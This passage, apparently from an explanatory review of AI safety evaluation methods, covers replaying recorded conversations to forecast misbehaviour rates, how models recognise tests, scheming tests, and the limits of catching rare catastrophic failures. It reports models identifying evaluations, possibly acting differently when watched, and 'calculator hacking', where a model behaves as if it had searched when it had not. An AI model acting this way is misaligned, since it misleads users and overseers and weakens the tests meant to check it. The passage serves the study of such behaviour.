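| Tests for exploiting flaws in scoring | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| AIME mathematics problems | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, led to most of the classifications. Recognising an AIME problem as a test probably does little harm, because the correct answer is the same in an exam and at work. Recognition is more worrying in the scheming tests, which measure what the model does when it could deceive somebody.

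The replays correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the replays were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They came closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, and the planned statistical test found no significant advantage.

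The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. If the refund assistant looks up orders, for example, a replay needs a copy of the order records as they were at the time. In a separate experiment with programming sessions, a model mistook 11.6% of simulated replies for real ones. That share rose to 49.5% when the simulator also had the original files, past tool responses and other records.

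*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) also starts from real programming sessions. It judges the realism of the resulting tests by comparing them with 30 real sessions, 10 of which contain misbehaviour. If all 30 had been harmless, a model could have identified the tests by the misbehaviour they were designed to provoke.

Outside testers can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll used their WildChat sample to estimate rates of misbehaviour for five OpenAI models. 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in real use. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, which is rare in WildChat.

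Sheahan and Carroll also compared a ranking of 11 models on WildChat with one from Petri's invented, high-stakes scenarios. The rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This may be because ordinary conversations reveal something about how models behave in serious situations, or because Petri's overall score depends mostly on ordinary failures. They don't know which explanation is right, so the agreement is weak evidence that replays can replace tests for serious failures.

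Rare failures are the main limitation of replaying recorded conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations has only about a 9.5% chance of containing one, and a 95% chance would take about 30 million. Testers could instead sample more heavily from risky conversations and weight the results to correct for this, but the records must still contain the right kind of conversation. If the shop lets its assistant issue refunds for the first time, no earlier conversation shows what happens when a customer persuades it to pay out thousands of dollars. The testers have to write that conversation themselves, even if the model may recognise it as a test.
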